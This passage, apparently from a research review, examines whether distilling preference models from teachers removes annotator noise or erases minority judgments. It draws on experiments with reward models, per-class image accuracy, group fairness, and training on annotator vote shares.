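The new method won easily on both sets, but its advantage was not clearly larger on the doubtful pairs. Differences of one or two points could be due to chance in a test of this size. Nath and colleagues see the results as support for their view that the method handles uncertain preferences especially well. The high win rate on doubtful pairs is consistent with that view, but the equally high win rate on clear pairs suggests a more general advantage. Individual uncertainty also differs from disagreement within a group, since everyone might lean slightly towards A, or two camps might hold opposite views with complete confidence.

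The design of the method, called DRDO, makes it even harder to credit the teacher. An extra output on the student learns to match the teacher's margins, but the student learns what to write directly from the human labels. Each label's weight includes the factor $(1-p_w)^\gamma$, where $p_w$ is the probability that the student prefers the labelled winner. With $\gamma = 2$, the factor is 0.01 when that probability is 90%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.81 at 10%. The factor therefore gives the most weight to labels with the lowest $p_w$. These would include both slips and minority votes, so this part of the method emphasizes them instead of filtering them out.

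In a small test on 40 prompts, the full method beat distillation alone 90% to 10%. Distillation alone, which doesn't use the labels, trains the student's extra output to match the teacher's margins. It changes the student's writing only indirectly, through the layers that text generation shares with that output. The loss of Fisch and colleagues acts on the policy's own probabilities, so the result is only weak evidence about their approach.

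Nath and colleagues also report average win rates of 72% to 76% for their three larger students on general instructions. The teacher reward model judged that test, and it naturally favours a student trained on its scores. GPT-4 Turbo, an outside judge, preferred the Phi-3-Mini student to DPO 62% of the time on a separate set of instructions.

### Larger and more specialised teachers

Zhou and colleagues trained reward models instead of policies. Their student had 3 billion parameters, and its teacher was either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, an open model. In their main test, the baseline was the same student trained on the teacher's choice of winner for each pair, and neither model was trained on human labels. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with one designated winner each, the student was 79.5% accurate with GPT-4o as the teacher, compared with 70.3% for the baseline. With Qwen3-14B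 as the teacher, the student was 80.2% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the baseline.

| RewardBench accuracy | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| teacher's choice of winner | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| + differences between its scores | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| + rewritten response pairs | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| + training on its own answers | 79.5% | 80.2% |

The first addition offers a fairly clean comparison of hard and soft targets from the same teacher. It added 2.4 and 3.9 points, between a quarter and a half of the total gain. This supports the theoretical argument that a graded target gives a student more information than a label that only identifies the winner. However, the teacher's scores may not match people's votes. A three-point gap in quality becomes a margin of 3, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to 95% agreement, even if people actually split seven to three.

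For the next addition, the teacher corrected the rejected response with as few changes as possible. In one example, the rejected response used `L[0]` to get the last element of a Python list, and the teacher changed it to `L[-1]`. The researchers then kept only pairs with a large enough difference in score. Training on these pairs should help a reward model notice real errors. But the filter also removes most of the pairs on which careful people would disagree, since it drops pairs that differ little in quality.

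The researchers also ran the test with a dataset that already had preference labels, keeping only the pairs on which the teacher agreed with the original label. The student scored 73.8% after ordinary training on labels without a teacher, compared with 83.6% and 84.5% with the full method. This filter could have removed both mistakes and minority judgments. If seven in ten people preferred A on a group of similar pairs and the teacher always chose A, the filter would delete every pair labelled B. A benchmark with one winner per pair would give the student a higher score whether the filter had removed mistakes or minority judgments.

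A consistent teacher can also introduce errors. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle mistakes without being swayed by style. On its hardest part, GPT-4o was right 48.2% of the time, but a student trained on its choices was right only 13.6% of the time, far worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues argue that students trained this way rely on shortcuts such as length and formatting, which often differ between good and bad responses. The full method raised the student's score to 32.2%, still below chance. This roughly fits Lambert's rule of thumb that synthetic labels are low in noise but high in bias.

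A student can also beat a model trained on labels for reasons largely unrelated to label errors or minority judgments. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before naming a winner. They used reinforcement learning to train three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and safety. The student then wrote its own critiques, and the teacher for that subject guided it word by word, based on the probability the teacher assigned to each word. The baseline was a model of the same size, 7 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning on the same 74,000 pairs, with the three subjects mixed together. Apart from format checks, its only feedback on a judgment was whether it had named the labelled winner.

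The evaluation again treated benchmark labels as correct. The distilled student's average score was 4.6% to 5.6% higher than the baseline's in relative terms, depending on the starting model. For the student built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 69.1% on RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, but only from 70.1% to 71.6% on RM-Bench.

Su and colleagues attribute the gain to more detailed feedback and less interference between subjects. When they added safety to a mixture of mathematics and code, the baseline lost 3.0 points in mathematics, while the distilled student lost 1.0. Their explanation doesn't depend on label noise, which they didn't measure.

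In their method, critiques of mathematical answers were long and made up 63% of the text the student wrote, compared with 15% for safety. Without a correction for this imbalance, the student lost 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety, while mathematics barely changed. A small group of annotators can lose influence over a pooled reward model in a similar way. The correction was possible because the subject of every pair was known, whereas pooled votes don't record who cast them.

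The benefits were less consistent on matters of taste. In creative writing, which was not part of the training, the distilled student scored 5.3 points higher than the baseline at picking the best of several responses but 2.8 points lower at comparing pairs.

### Teachers weaker than the student

So far the teachers have mostly been at least as capable as their students. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a teacher weaker than its student to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples for a much larger one. They also trained a second copy of the large model directly on correct labels, and measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and this second copy the student closed.

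In the reward modelling test, the "correct" labels were human comparisons from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually closed only about 10% of the gap between their teacher and a comparison model trained on the human labels, and almost never more than 20%. If the teacher had scored 60% and the comparison model 75%, closing 10% of the gap would take the student to 61.5%. The students improved on their teachers, but human labels were much more useful to them than the teacher's labels.

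The students also copied their teachers' mistakes. When student and teacher differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. In many cases, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some of the teachers' errors. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. In preference data, though, a teacher's "mistake" is any disagreement with the recorded human label. If people split seven to three in favor of A over B, a teacher that always chose A would be marked wrong whenever the label came from someone who preferred B.

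Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison between human labels and a teacher's scores in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, after removing tied pairs. They trained a small reward model on half of each training set and used it to assign soft labels to the other half. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the soft labels alone and, separately, the same model on the dataset's own labels. To test the models on new pairs, they treated the dataset's labels as correct.

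| Accuracy on new pairs | Llama, dataset's labels | Llama, teacher's labels | Qwen, dataset's labels | Qwen, teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 75.7% | 79.2% | 72.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 76.7% | 77.4% | 76.6% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 73.1% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 90.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
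| RAIL | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 88.8% |

The teacher's labels gave better results in five of the twelve comparisons, but on average they were 1.0 point worse. Not all the original labels are human, since UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. Anthropic's are human, and on its harmlessness data both students did about 0.6 points better with the teacher's labels, although the teachers themselves were right only 70% and 72% of the time. That gain is about 13 of 2,298 test pairs, which could easily be chance. People who say that distillation cleans labels have this kind of result in mind, but even if the gain is real, the student may have either corrected annotators' mistakes or sided with the majority on a few more pairs that people disagree about.

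The worst results came from HelpSteer3, where students lost 3.6 and 6.6 points. HelpSteer3 collects graded preferences from several annotators, and averaging them probably leaves less noise for a teacher to remove, so the theory would predict a smaller benefit. A simpler possible explanation is that the HelpSteer3 teacher was worse because it learned from only 8,854 pairs, compared with 57,698 for Anthropic's helpfulness data.

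Le and colleagues were mainly interested in how well the students performed on a dataset they hadn't trained on. Even with the original labels, a model trained on one dataset scored an average of 5.2 points lower on another than a model trained on that other dataset. Switching to the teacher's labels lowered the score by a further 1.2 points. Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data scored 61.0% with the original labels but 54.4% with the teacher's. On average, then, the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of labels. Different annotators may partly explain this, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and labelling rules, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

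The researchers then added a penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to those of the original language model. With this penalty, students trained on the teacher's labels did on average 0.1 points better on new pairs from the same dataset than models trained on the original labels. The extra drop on other datasets shrank to 0.2 points. This comparison doesn't show that the teacher caused the improvement, because the models trained on the original labels didn't have the penalty.

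They also tried a technique from Burns and colleagues that rewards a student for being confident, even when it disagrees with its teacher. On language tasks with the largest gap between student and teacher, it had raised the share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. On preferences, students trained this way were 1.6 points behind models trained on the original labels, compared with 1.0 points without the technique. Rewarding confidence makes sense when every question has a right answer, but not on pairs where people really disagree.

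### Scoring students on individual votes

A higher score in any of these experiments means the student recovered a reference answer more often, or a judge preferred its responses more often. The reference or judge was an original GLUE label, an oracle reward model, another language model, or the winner listed in a dataset or benchmark. None of the experiments trained the same student on raw human labels and on a teacher's scores, then tested both versions against individual annotators' judgments. Le and colleagues compared similar training conditions, but they scored each test pair against a single label.

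Using individual votes would help only if accuracy were replaced with another measure, because accuracy ignores how strongly a student prefers one response. Cross-entropy, where lower is better, takes this into account. If 70% of new annotators choose A, a student that gives A a probability of 0.7 would score 0.61, and one that gives it 0.95 would score 0.93. But these scores would be the same whether the votes for B were mistakes or sincere judgments, so a student that corrected for mistakes would score worse than one that reproduced them.

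Asking each test annotator twice, and keeping only the votes they repeat, would solve much of this problem. In the divided case, everyone repeats their vote and A's share stays at 70%. In the error case, people record A twice with probability 0.49 and B twice with probability 0.09, so A's share of the repeated votes rises to 84%.

| Cross-entropy on repeated votes | Student gives A 0.70 | Student gives A 0.85 |
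|---|---|---|
| error case | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| divided case | 0.61 | 0.68 |

If a teacher raised the student's output from 0.70 to 0.85, the score would improve in the error case and worsen in the divided case. Accuracy against a majority label would stay at 100% in both cases.

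## Experiments that measure the student group by group

A student's average score can rise while its results get worse for a small group. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers usually report how much of the teacher's performance a student keeps on one main measure, and rarely what it loses elsewhere. Most experiments that report results by group come from image recognition, where each picture belongs to a known category, or class, so researchers can score each class separately.

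### Rare and difficult classes

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained only on the original labels with identical networks that also learned from a teacher of the same design. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Those ten classes make up 1% of the test set, so this drop lowers the average by less than 0.03 points.

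The researchers repeated the comparison on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes. They also made skewed versions of both, in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

| Change in accuracy from distillation (points) | All classes | Hardest classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.4 | −2.6 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.9 | +2.5 (worst ten) |
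| CIFAR-100, skewed | +2.2 | −1.5 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.9 (worst one) |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | +1.9 | +4.4 (worst one) |

Distillation helped the hardest classes in three of the five cases, so it doesn't always hurt them, even when some classes are rare. On the skewed CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst ten classes fell from 2.3%, which was already very low, to 0.9%. Each network is scored on its own ten worst classes, so the two figures may cover different classes.

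Later results are similarly mixed. Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, ran 12 comparisons on skewed versions of TinyImageNet (200 classes). Ordinary distillation raised average accuracy in all 12 but lowered accuracy on the rarest third of classes in six. In six comparisons on skewed versions of the full ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the rarest third every time.

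Lukasik and colleagues traced the losses to classes that the teacher gets confidently wrong. They sorted the classes of the skewed CIFAR-100 into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the sets, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the correct one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher on those sets. If the teacher gives a rare animal a probability of 10% and a common lookalike 80%, the student learns to reproduce both numbers. In the version of their paper published in 2022, they also prove that distillation can harm underrepresented groups in some regression problems.

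### Correcting the teacher or the student

The obvious remedy is to trust the teacher less where it is unreliable. Lukasik and colleagues estimated the teacher's reliability for each class on held-out images, then used it to divide the weight between the teacher's predictions and the original labels. When there are many classes, the teacher's share is close to the average probability it assigned to the correct class. Compared with ordinary distillation, this raised average accuracy on the skewed CIFAR-100 from 45.4% to 48.6%, and accuracy on the worst ten classes from 0.9% to 4.2%.

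The improvement didn't hold up well in a later comparison by a team that included two of the same researchers. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) found that on the skewed CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class was 44% with the remedy and 60% with ordinary distillation. On the skewed CIFAR-100, the remedy lowered average accuracy and left accuracy on the worst class at zero.

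Wang and colleagues instead changed the training objectives. A standard objective minimises the average loss over all images, a balanced one gives every class equal weight, and a robust one minimises the loss on the class where it is highest. They tried all nine combinations of these objectives for teacher and student. On all six datasets, the combination with the best worst-class accuracy used a robust objective for the teacher, the student or both, but using it for both was best on only one dataset.

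The teacher with the highest accuracy on a weak class often did not produce the student with the highest accuracy on that class. On the skewed CIFAR-10, a robust teacher had a worst-class accuracy of 74.8%, but a robust student trained on its outputs reached only 69.2%. A balanced teacher had a worst-class accuracy of 68.5%, and its robust student reached 75.6%.

Their theory offers an explanation. For a robust student, a good teacher is one whose probability for a class rises and falls with the true probability, even if it is too high or too low overall. In symbols, the teacher's probability $p_y(x)$ for class $y$ should satisfy

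$$\frac{p_y(x)}{\text{average of } p_y}=\frac{\eta_y(x)}{\text{average of } \eta_y},$$

where $\eta_y(x)$ is the true probability for image $x$. Wang and colleagues give the example of a teacher that doubles every probability for cats and halves every probability for pandas. This teacher never answers "panda", yet it passes the test perfectly, and a student that rescales its outputs can learn to recognise pandas.

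The same could happen with preferences. Suppose a teacher always gives the shorter response half its real support, so that 30% becomes 15% and 60% becomes 30%. The teacher then never favours the shorter response, but a developer who knew how much support short responses have overall could double the figures to recover the real ones. If the teacher supplied only hard targets, the longer response would be the target every time, and the developer would have no percentages to rescale.

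Kim's remedy also depends on knowing how much total probability each group should receive. On a sample batch from the skewed CIFAR-100, the teacher gave 44% of its total probability to the most common third of classes and 26% to the rarest third. Kim rescaled the outputs so that each third received the same total, and gave each third equal weight in a second part of the loss. In all 12 TinyImageNet comparisons, the rarest classes did better than without distillation. Equal totals make sense for these datasets because the test set contains equally many images of every class. There is no such reason to give every opinion the same total in preference data, so a developer would have to find out how many people hold each one.

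### Groups of people

Some studies group the data by race, sex or age instead of by class. Lukasik and colleagues distilled a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points overall but fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found more encouraging results in *What's Left After Distillation?* (2024). They varied the temperature, a number by which developers divide a teacher's scores before converting them to probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 95% into 81%, and a temperature of 10 turns it into 57%. Developers divide the student's scores by the same number during training, so a perfect copy of the teacher still gives 95% in normal use. A high temperature therefore doesn't add dissent that the teacher lacks.

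The first experiments used image collections with equally common classes. Distillation significantly changed the relative accuracy of as many as 41% of classes, some for the better and some for the worse. The test should flag about 5% of classes by chance. It flagged roughly that share on CIFAR-100 at low temperatures, but far more on ImageNet. With one pair of networks, the student differed from an undistilled network on 77 classes at temperature 2 and on 408 at temperature 10. The number of classes on which it differed from its teacher fell from 314 to 86, which shows that the student was taking on the teacher's strengths and weaknesses.

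This mostly helped in the fairness tests, which measured the largest gap between groups in how often a model correctly or wrongly gives a positive answer. A smaller gap is fairer.

| Largest gap between groups (points) | Teacher | Student without distillation | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| smiling in celebrity photos, by age | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| toxic posts, by whether they mention race | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
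| toxic posts, by whether they mention gender | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

The distilled figures are for temperatures of 9 or 10, and the benefit disappeared at 20 and above. In every row, the teacher was fairer than the undistilled student, so copying it made the student fairer too. On rare classes, copying the teacher did harm because the teacher performed poorly on them. But students don't always copy their teachers. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that students distilled from teachers trained with bias-reduction methods ended up more biased than those teachers, and that their predictions often differed from the teachers' on test data unlike the training data.

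The gap between groups can shrink without any group being better off. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled speech recognition models with their teachers in 27 settings. Distillation reduced the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups of speakers in 21 settings, but overall error rose in all 27. If errors rise from 10% to 15% for one group and from 20% to 28% for another, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.87, even though the second group's error rate rose by more percentage points.

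### Why a rare class is only a partial analogy

When a student mislabels a picture of a panda, a rare class in its training data, nobody disputes that the student is wrong, and more pictures of pandas would probably help. A single model could in principle get every class right. With a minority judgment, people disagree about the same item, so a model that names one winner has to go against somebody, however many votes it learns from. The minority's votes needn't be scarce either, since 30% of a large dataset is a lot of votes.

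The difference matters for the remedy of Lukasik and colleagues. Suppose a teacher correctly gives A a probability of 0.7, and a developer treats votes for A and votes for B as two classes. The formula then gives the teacher a weight of 0.4 on votes for A and 0 on votes for B. The resulting targets for A average 0.62 instead of 0.7, which overstates support for B. Because the formula treats every vote for B as a correct answer that the teacher missed, it would overstate that support even if all those votes were slips.

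Measures of fairness between groups have a different limitation, because they usually compare groups of people described in the data, not groups of annotators. In the test on toxic posts, the groups depended on whom a post mentioned. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used the HateXplain posts but merged "hateful" and "offensive" into one label, which removes the many disagreements Muhumuza and colleagues found between those two labels. Even without the merger, a model could have identical error rates on posts about every race while predicting the majority label on every disputed post.

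These studies are still relevant to minority judgments because they show that the average can rise while a small group does worse, and that the teacher's treatment of the group strongly affects the student's. They cannot show how often distillation erases the views of people who disagree.

### Majority and minority teachers for a reward model

The closest evidence on reward models comes from Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*. They studied personalised reward models, which receive information about the user as well as the prompt and response. These models can therefore score the same response differently for different people. Their model learned a separate representation for each user and was also given examples of responses the user had liked.

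Zhao and colleagues simulated all the users. For the Personal-LLM dataset, they started with prompts that each had eight responses, already scored by ten existing reward models. Each of the 100 users was a set of weights on those ten reward models. For every prompt, the user preferred the response with the highest weighted score and rejected the one with the lowest. The researchers drew the weights so that nearly all of a user's weight fell on one reward model, so the 100 users amount to about ten judges, each repeated several times. The minority was the 15 users whose choices the others shared least often.

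The DSP dataset contains responses to the same prompts in five styles, and each of 500 users was assigned one favourite. Sixty percent preferred an academic style and 25% a business style. The minority was three groups of 5% each, who preferred entertainment, literature or the original unstyled response. In every comparison, the user preferred the response in their favourite style to one drawn at random from the other four.

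Every label follows from a rule, so the data contain no labeling errors. This makes the experiment a clean test of whether distillation loses minority preferences, but it can't show whether distillation removes noise. Each user has fixed tastes, and most real disagreements are probably less clear-cut than a choice between the best and worst of eight responses.

The researchers first trained a base model on everyone's pairs. Because 85% of the users belonged to the majority, they treated it as the majority's teacher. They then trained a copy further on the minority's pairs alone, which produced a minority specialist. The student began as a copy of this specialist and trained on everyone's pairs with the loss

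$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(m_T),\,\sigma(m_S)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the labels, and CE is the cross-entropy between the probabilities implied by the teacher's margin $m_T$ and the student's margin $m_S$. For each pair, $m_T$ comes from the minority specialist if the user belongs to the minority and from the base model otherwise. The developer needs to know users' groups only during training.

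| Accuracy | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| base model, personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| specialist distilled from the base model only | 71.3% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
| specialist distilled with routing | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

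The ordinary reward model did worse than guessing for DSP's minority, probably because it had learned the styles that the other 85% liked. Information about users corrected much of this. In one of the paper's examples, a user who likes a literary style prefers rhyming advice on job hunting. The base model's margin of −3.8 gave the rhyming response about a 2% chance of being preferred, while the routed student's margin of 0.7 gave it about 66%.

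### What the comparison isolates

Distilling the base model into the minority specialist almost completely undid the specialist's training. Minority accuracy fell from 86.7% to 71.3% in Personal-LLM and from 82.7% to 69.6% in DSP, within about a point of the base model in both cases, while majority accuracy recovered. Successful copying should produce this result, since a student that matched the base model perfectly would have the same scores.

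The routed student scored 3.7 points higher for the minority in Personal-LLM and 4.9 points higher in DSP. As the paper describes them, the two distilled students differ only in which teacher handles the minority's pairs, so the comparison isolates the effect of routing reasonably well. The gain in Personal-LLM is 11 of 300 test pairs, which could be luck. The gain in DSP is about 73 of 1,500, which is less likely to be luck, though Zhao and colleagues report no error bars.

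With routing, the student kept only 29% of the specialist's gain over the base model in Personal-LLM and 37% in DSP. It scored 75.0% for Personal-LLM's minority, where a perfect copy of both teachers would have scored 86.7%. The student may not have reliably inferred from a user's history which teacher to imitate, or the majority's pairs may have dominated training because there were far more of them.

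The experiment can't separate these explanations because it lacks a control in which the minority specialist is trained further on everyone's original labels without a teacher. If that had also lowered its minority accuracy to about 70%, the imbalance in the data alone would be enough to explain the loss. One variant replaced distillation with supervised fine-tuning and scored 73.7% and 67.4% for the two minorities. But the paper describes this fine-tuning as imitating responses, so it may not have used the comparisons in the same way.

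Zhao and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, training a model without a teacher and giving the minority's pairs 1.1 to 1.3 times the usual weight. It scored 73.3% for Personal-LLM's minority and 72.7% for DSP's, less than two points behind the routed student. Its majority accuracy in DSP was 2.3 points lower than with routing, which supports the researchers' claim that routing reduces the trade-off between minority and majority accuracy. However, they chose the weight that best protected the majority, so a heavier one might have helped the minority more.

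### Whose preferences the student receives

The results are consistent with distillation simply passing on the preferences of whichever teacher the developer uses. Suppose 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. A teacher trained on the majority's judgments might give A a probability of 0.95, and one trained on the minority's might give it 0.05. The table shows the probability that a perfect student would assign to A.

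| Teacher | Pooled student | Student with information about the user |
|---|---|---|
| majority's teacher for everyone | 0.95 | 0.95 for everyone |
| minority's teacher for everyone | 0.05 | 0.05 for everyone |
| each voter's own group's teacher | 0.68 | 0.95 for the majority, 0.05 for the minority |

The pooled student's 0.68 is the average of its targets, $0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.05$. Routing would therefore roughly preserve the share of people who disagree, as the raw votes already do, but the student couldn't use that share to give each group what it prefers. PAFO's student could do this only because it received information about the user.

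Routing is also much easier when the groups are recorded, as the subjects were for Su and colleagues, than when votes are anonymous. Zhao and colleagues found Personal-LLM's minority by checking how all 99 other users would judge each user's pairs. They could do this because the users were simulated with formulas. With real annotators, a developer would need many people to judge the same pairs and a record of who gave each answer.

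## Experiments with targets that keep the annotators' split

A developer who doesn't know which group each annotator belongs to can't use PAFO's routing, but can still train on the vote share, the fraction of annotators who chose each option. That target is as stable as a teacher's output, and it keeps the minority's votes. If distillation helps only because its targets are stable, training on vote shares should help just as much.

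### Vote shares against majority labels

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on either majority labels or vote shares. The datasets were ChaosNLI (3,113 sentence pairs, with the same three labels as VariErr), POPQUORN (3,700 texts rated for politeness) and CIFAR-10H-Hard (1,103 small photographs, chosen to include many that people dispute). KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the vote shares, so lower is better.

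| | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, vote shares | KL, majority labels | KL, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Training on vote shares clearly improved accuracy on only one dataset, but it reduced KL divergence on all three, by 13%, 16% and 32%. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but these figures average 20%. Some reduction is unsurprising, because training on vote shares minimises KL divergence.

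A more independent test is whether the model is less certain about items that people dispute. Singh and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. Training on vote shares raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. The models therefore learned something about where people disagree, though a correlation of 0.28 is still weak.

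The researchers argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the vote share is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. That is reasonable, but it applies only to legitimate disagreement, and vote shares also include annotators' mistakes. A model that reproduced those mistakes would do well on every measure in this experiment except perhaps accuracy.

### Changing votes against a fixed share

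Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested whether the target needs to stay the same throughout training. They trained versions of a network for 200 passes through CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 photographs with many annotators' votes on each. One version learned from the vote shares. Another learned from a single vote, drawn at random for each photograph before every pass, so the label of a disputed photograph kept changing.

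| Target | Cross-entropy against vote shares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% |
| vote share | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| one random vote, redrawn every pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |
| the same, using another photograph's votes | 2.297 | 12.0% |

Training on the changing votes worked as well as training on the fixed vote share, which fits the earlier result that the two have the same expected loss. The majority label is as stable as the vote share, but it did much worse on cross-entropy. In this experiment, conflict between labels did no measurable harm, and the benefit came from matching each photograph with its own distribution of votes.

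The researchers also tried keeping each random vote for longer before redrawing it. Cross-entropy rose from 0.503 with a new vote every pass to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when they kept each vote for 5, 10 and 50 passes. Keeping votes longer made the results worse because the network had time to fit one person's answer. Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so developers can't redraw it. However, developers usually train reward models on each pair only once, so the models have less opportunity to memorise it.

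When the researchers kept only 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per photograph, training on individual votes beat training on vote shares in all 12 comparisons. With five votes, for example, redrawing individual votes gave a cross-entropy of 0.560, compared with 0.586 for the vote share. A share based on five votes is a rough estimate, and a network trained directly on it may fit its errors too closely. The advantage was larger on photographs where the sampled votes were further from the full distribution, which supports this explanation.

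The evidence is suggestive at best. With five runs per setting, none of the 12 differences could have passed the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons. Also, when the number of votes rose from 25 to 50, the vote-share model got worse by about as much as individual votes had helped at 25. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that developers with the raw votes must first make them consistent.

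### How many votes a split needs

A vote share from too few people can miss dissent. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained language models on ChaosNLI using random subsets of its 100 votes per item. Training on all 100 votes gave better results than training on majority labels, and the second and third columns below show how much of that improvement each subset achieved. The last column is a calculation for an item on which people split seven to three.

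| Votes per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation | Chance that a 70–30 pair looks unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 37% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 3% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | almost zero |

Three votes per item are enough to teach a model roughly how uncertain to be overall, but it takes 20 to 50 to teach it which items people dispute. Kohli found a similar pattern on DICES-990, a larger dataset related to the chatbot safety data described earlier, where three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Preference datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have three to five annotators per pair, so their vote shares lose much of the information about particular pairs.

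These percentages are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kohli used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training. Kohli also kept the number of items fixed, so the results don't show whether a developer with money for 10,000 votes should buy ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs or one vote on each of 10,000.

Label smoothing, a simpler alternative, moves a fixed amount of probability from the majority label to the other options on every item, so the model can't learn from these targets which items are more contested. Smoothing brought the model closer to the vote shares on average, but the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.49 for training on majority labels and 0.64 for training on vote shares. The strongest smoothing slightly beat training on vote shares for the most disputed third of items, but its KL divergence on the least disputed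 third was more than twice as high.

### Recalibrating a model trained on majority labels

If most of the improvement comes from making the model less certain overall, a developer may not need to retrain it. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues tested this in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), using 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram. Five crowdworkers rated each comment "mild", "moderate" or "severe", and the models predicted how those ratings split. All five workers gave the same rating to only 4.1% of the comments.

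The researchers trained a model on majority labels and then adjusted its probabilities in stages. They measured the squared error between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.069, because five votes are only a sample of what people think.

| Model | Squared error | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
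| + one number that reduces overconfidence | 0.182 | 50% |
| + richer adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| + 12-number adjustment fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| trained on vote shares, with the same adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

Without any adjustment, the model trained on vote shares had an error of 0.155, higher than that of the adjusted majority model. The researchers repeated the test on two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse of chatbots. Fixing overconfidence with a single number achieved 63% of the possible improvement on the irony dataset and 27% on the abuse dataset. Training on vote shares raised these figures to 67% and 32%.

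This result partly eases concerns about hard targets. The model trained on majority labels retained some information about the split, and adding a few parameters recovered most of what it would have learned from vote shares. Fitting those parameters takes very little data about disagreement. The adjustment worked as well with one vote per comment as with all five, because the researchers fitted it to the whole dataset at once.

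But the result also shows that a reward model can score better on vote shares without distinguishing divided pairs from unanimous ones. Suppose a model gives two pairs a margin of 3, which corresponds to 95% support for A. Everyone prefers A on one pair, but only 70% do on the other. Dividing both margins by the number that minimizes the average squared error reduces them to 1.73, or 85% support. The error falls by about a third, from 0.033 to 0.0225, but the model still predicts the same support for both pairs. Dividing every margin by the same number also leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-N sampling would return the same response as before.

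Bisharat and colleagues found this limitation in their own data. Using the model's uncertainty to pick out contested comments scored 0.54 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Recalibration didn't help, and neither did training on vote shares. The correlation between the model's confidence and human disagreement was 0.117 for the model trained on vote shares and 0.116 for one trained on majority labels.

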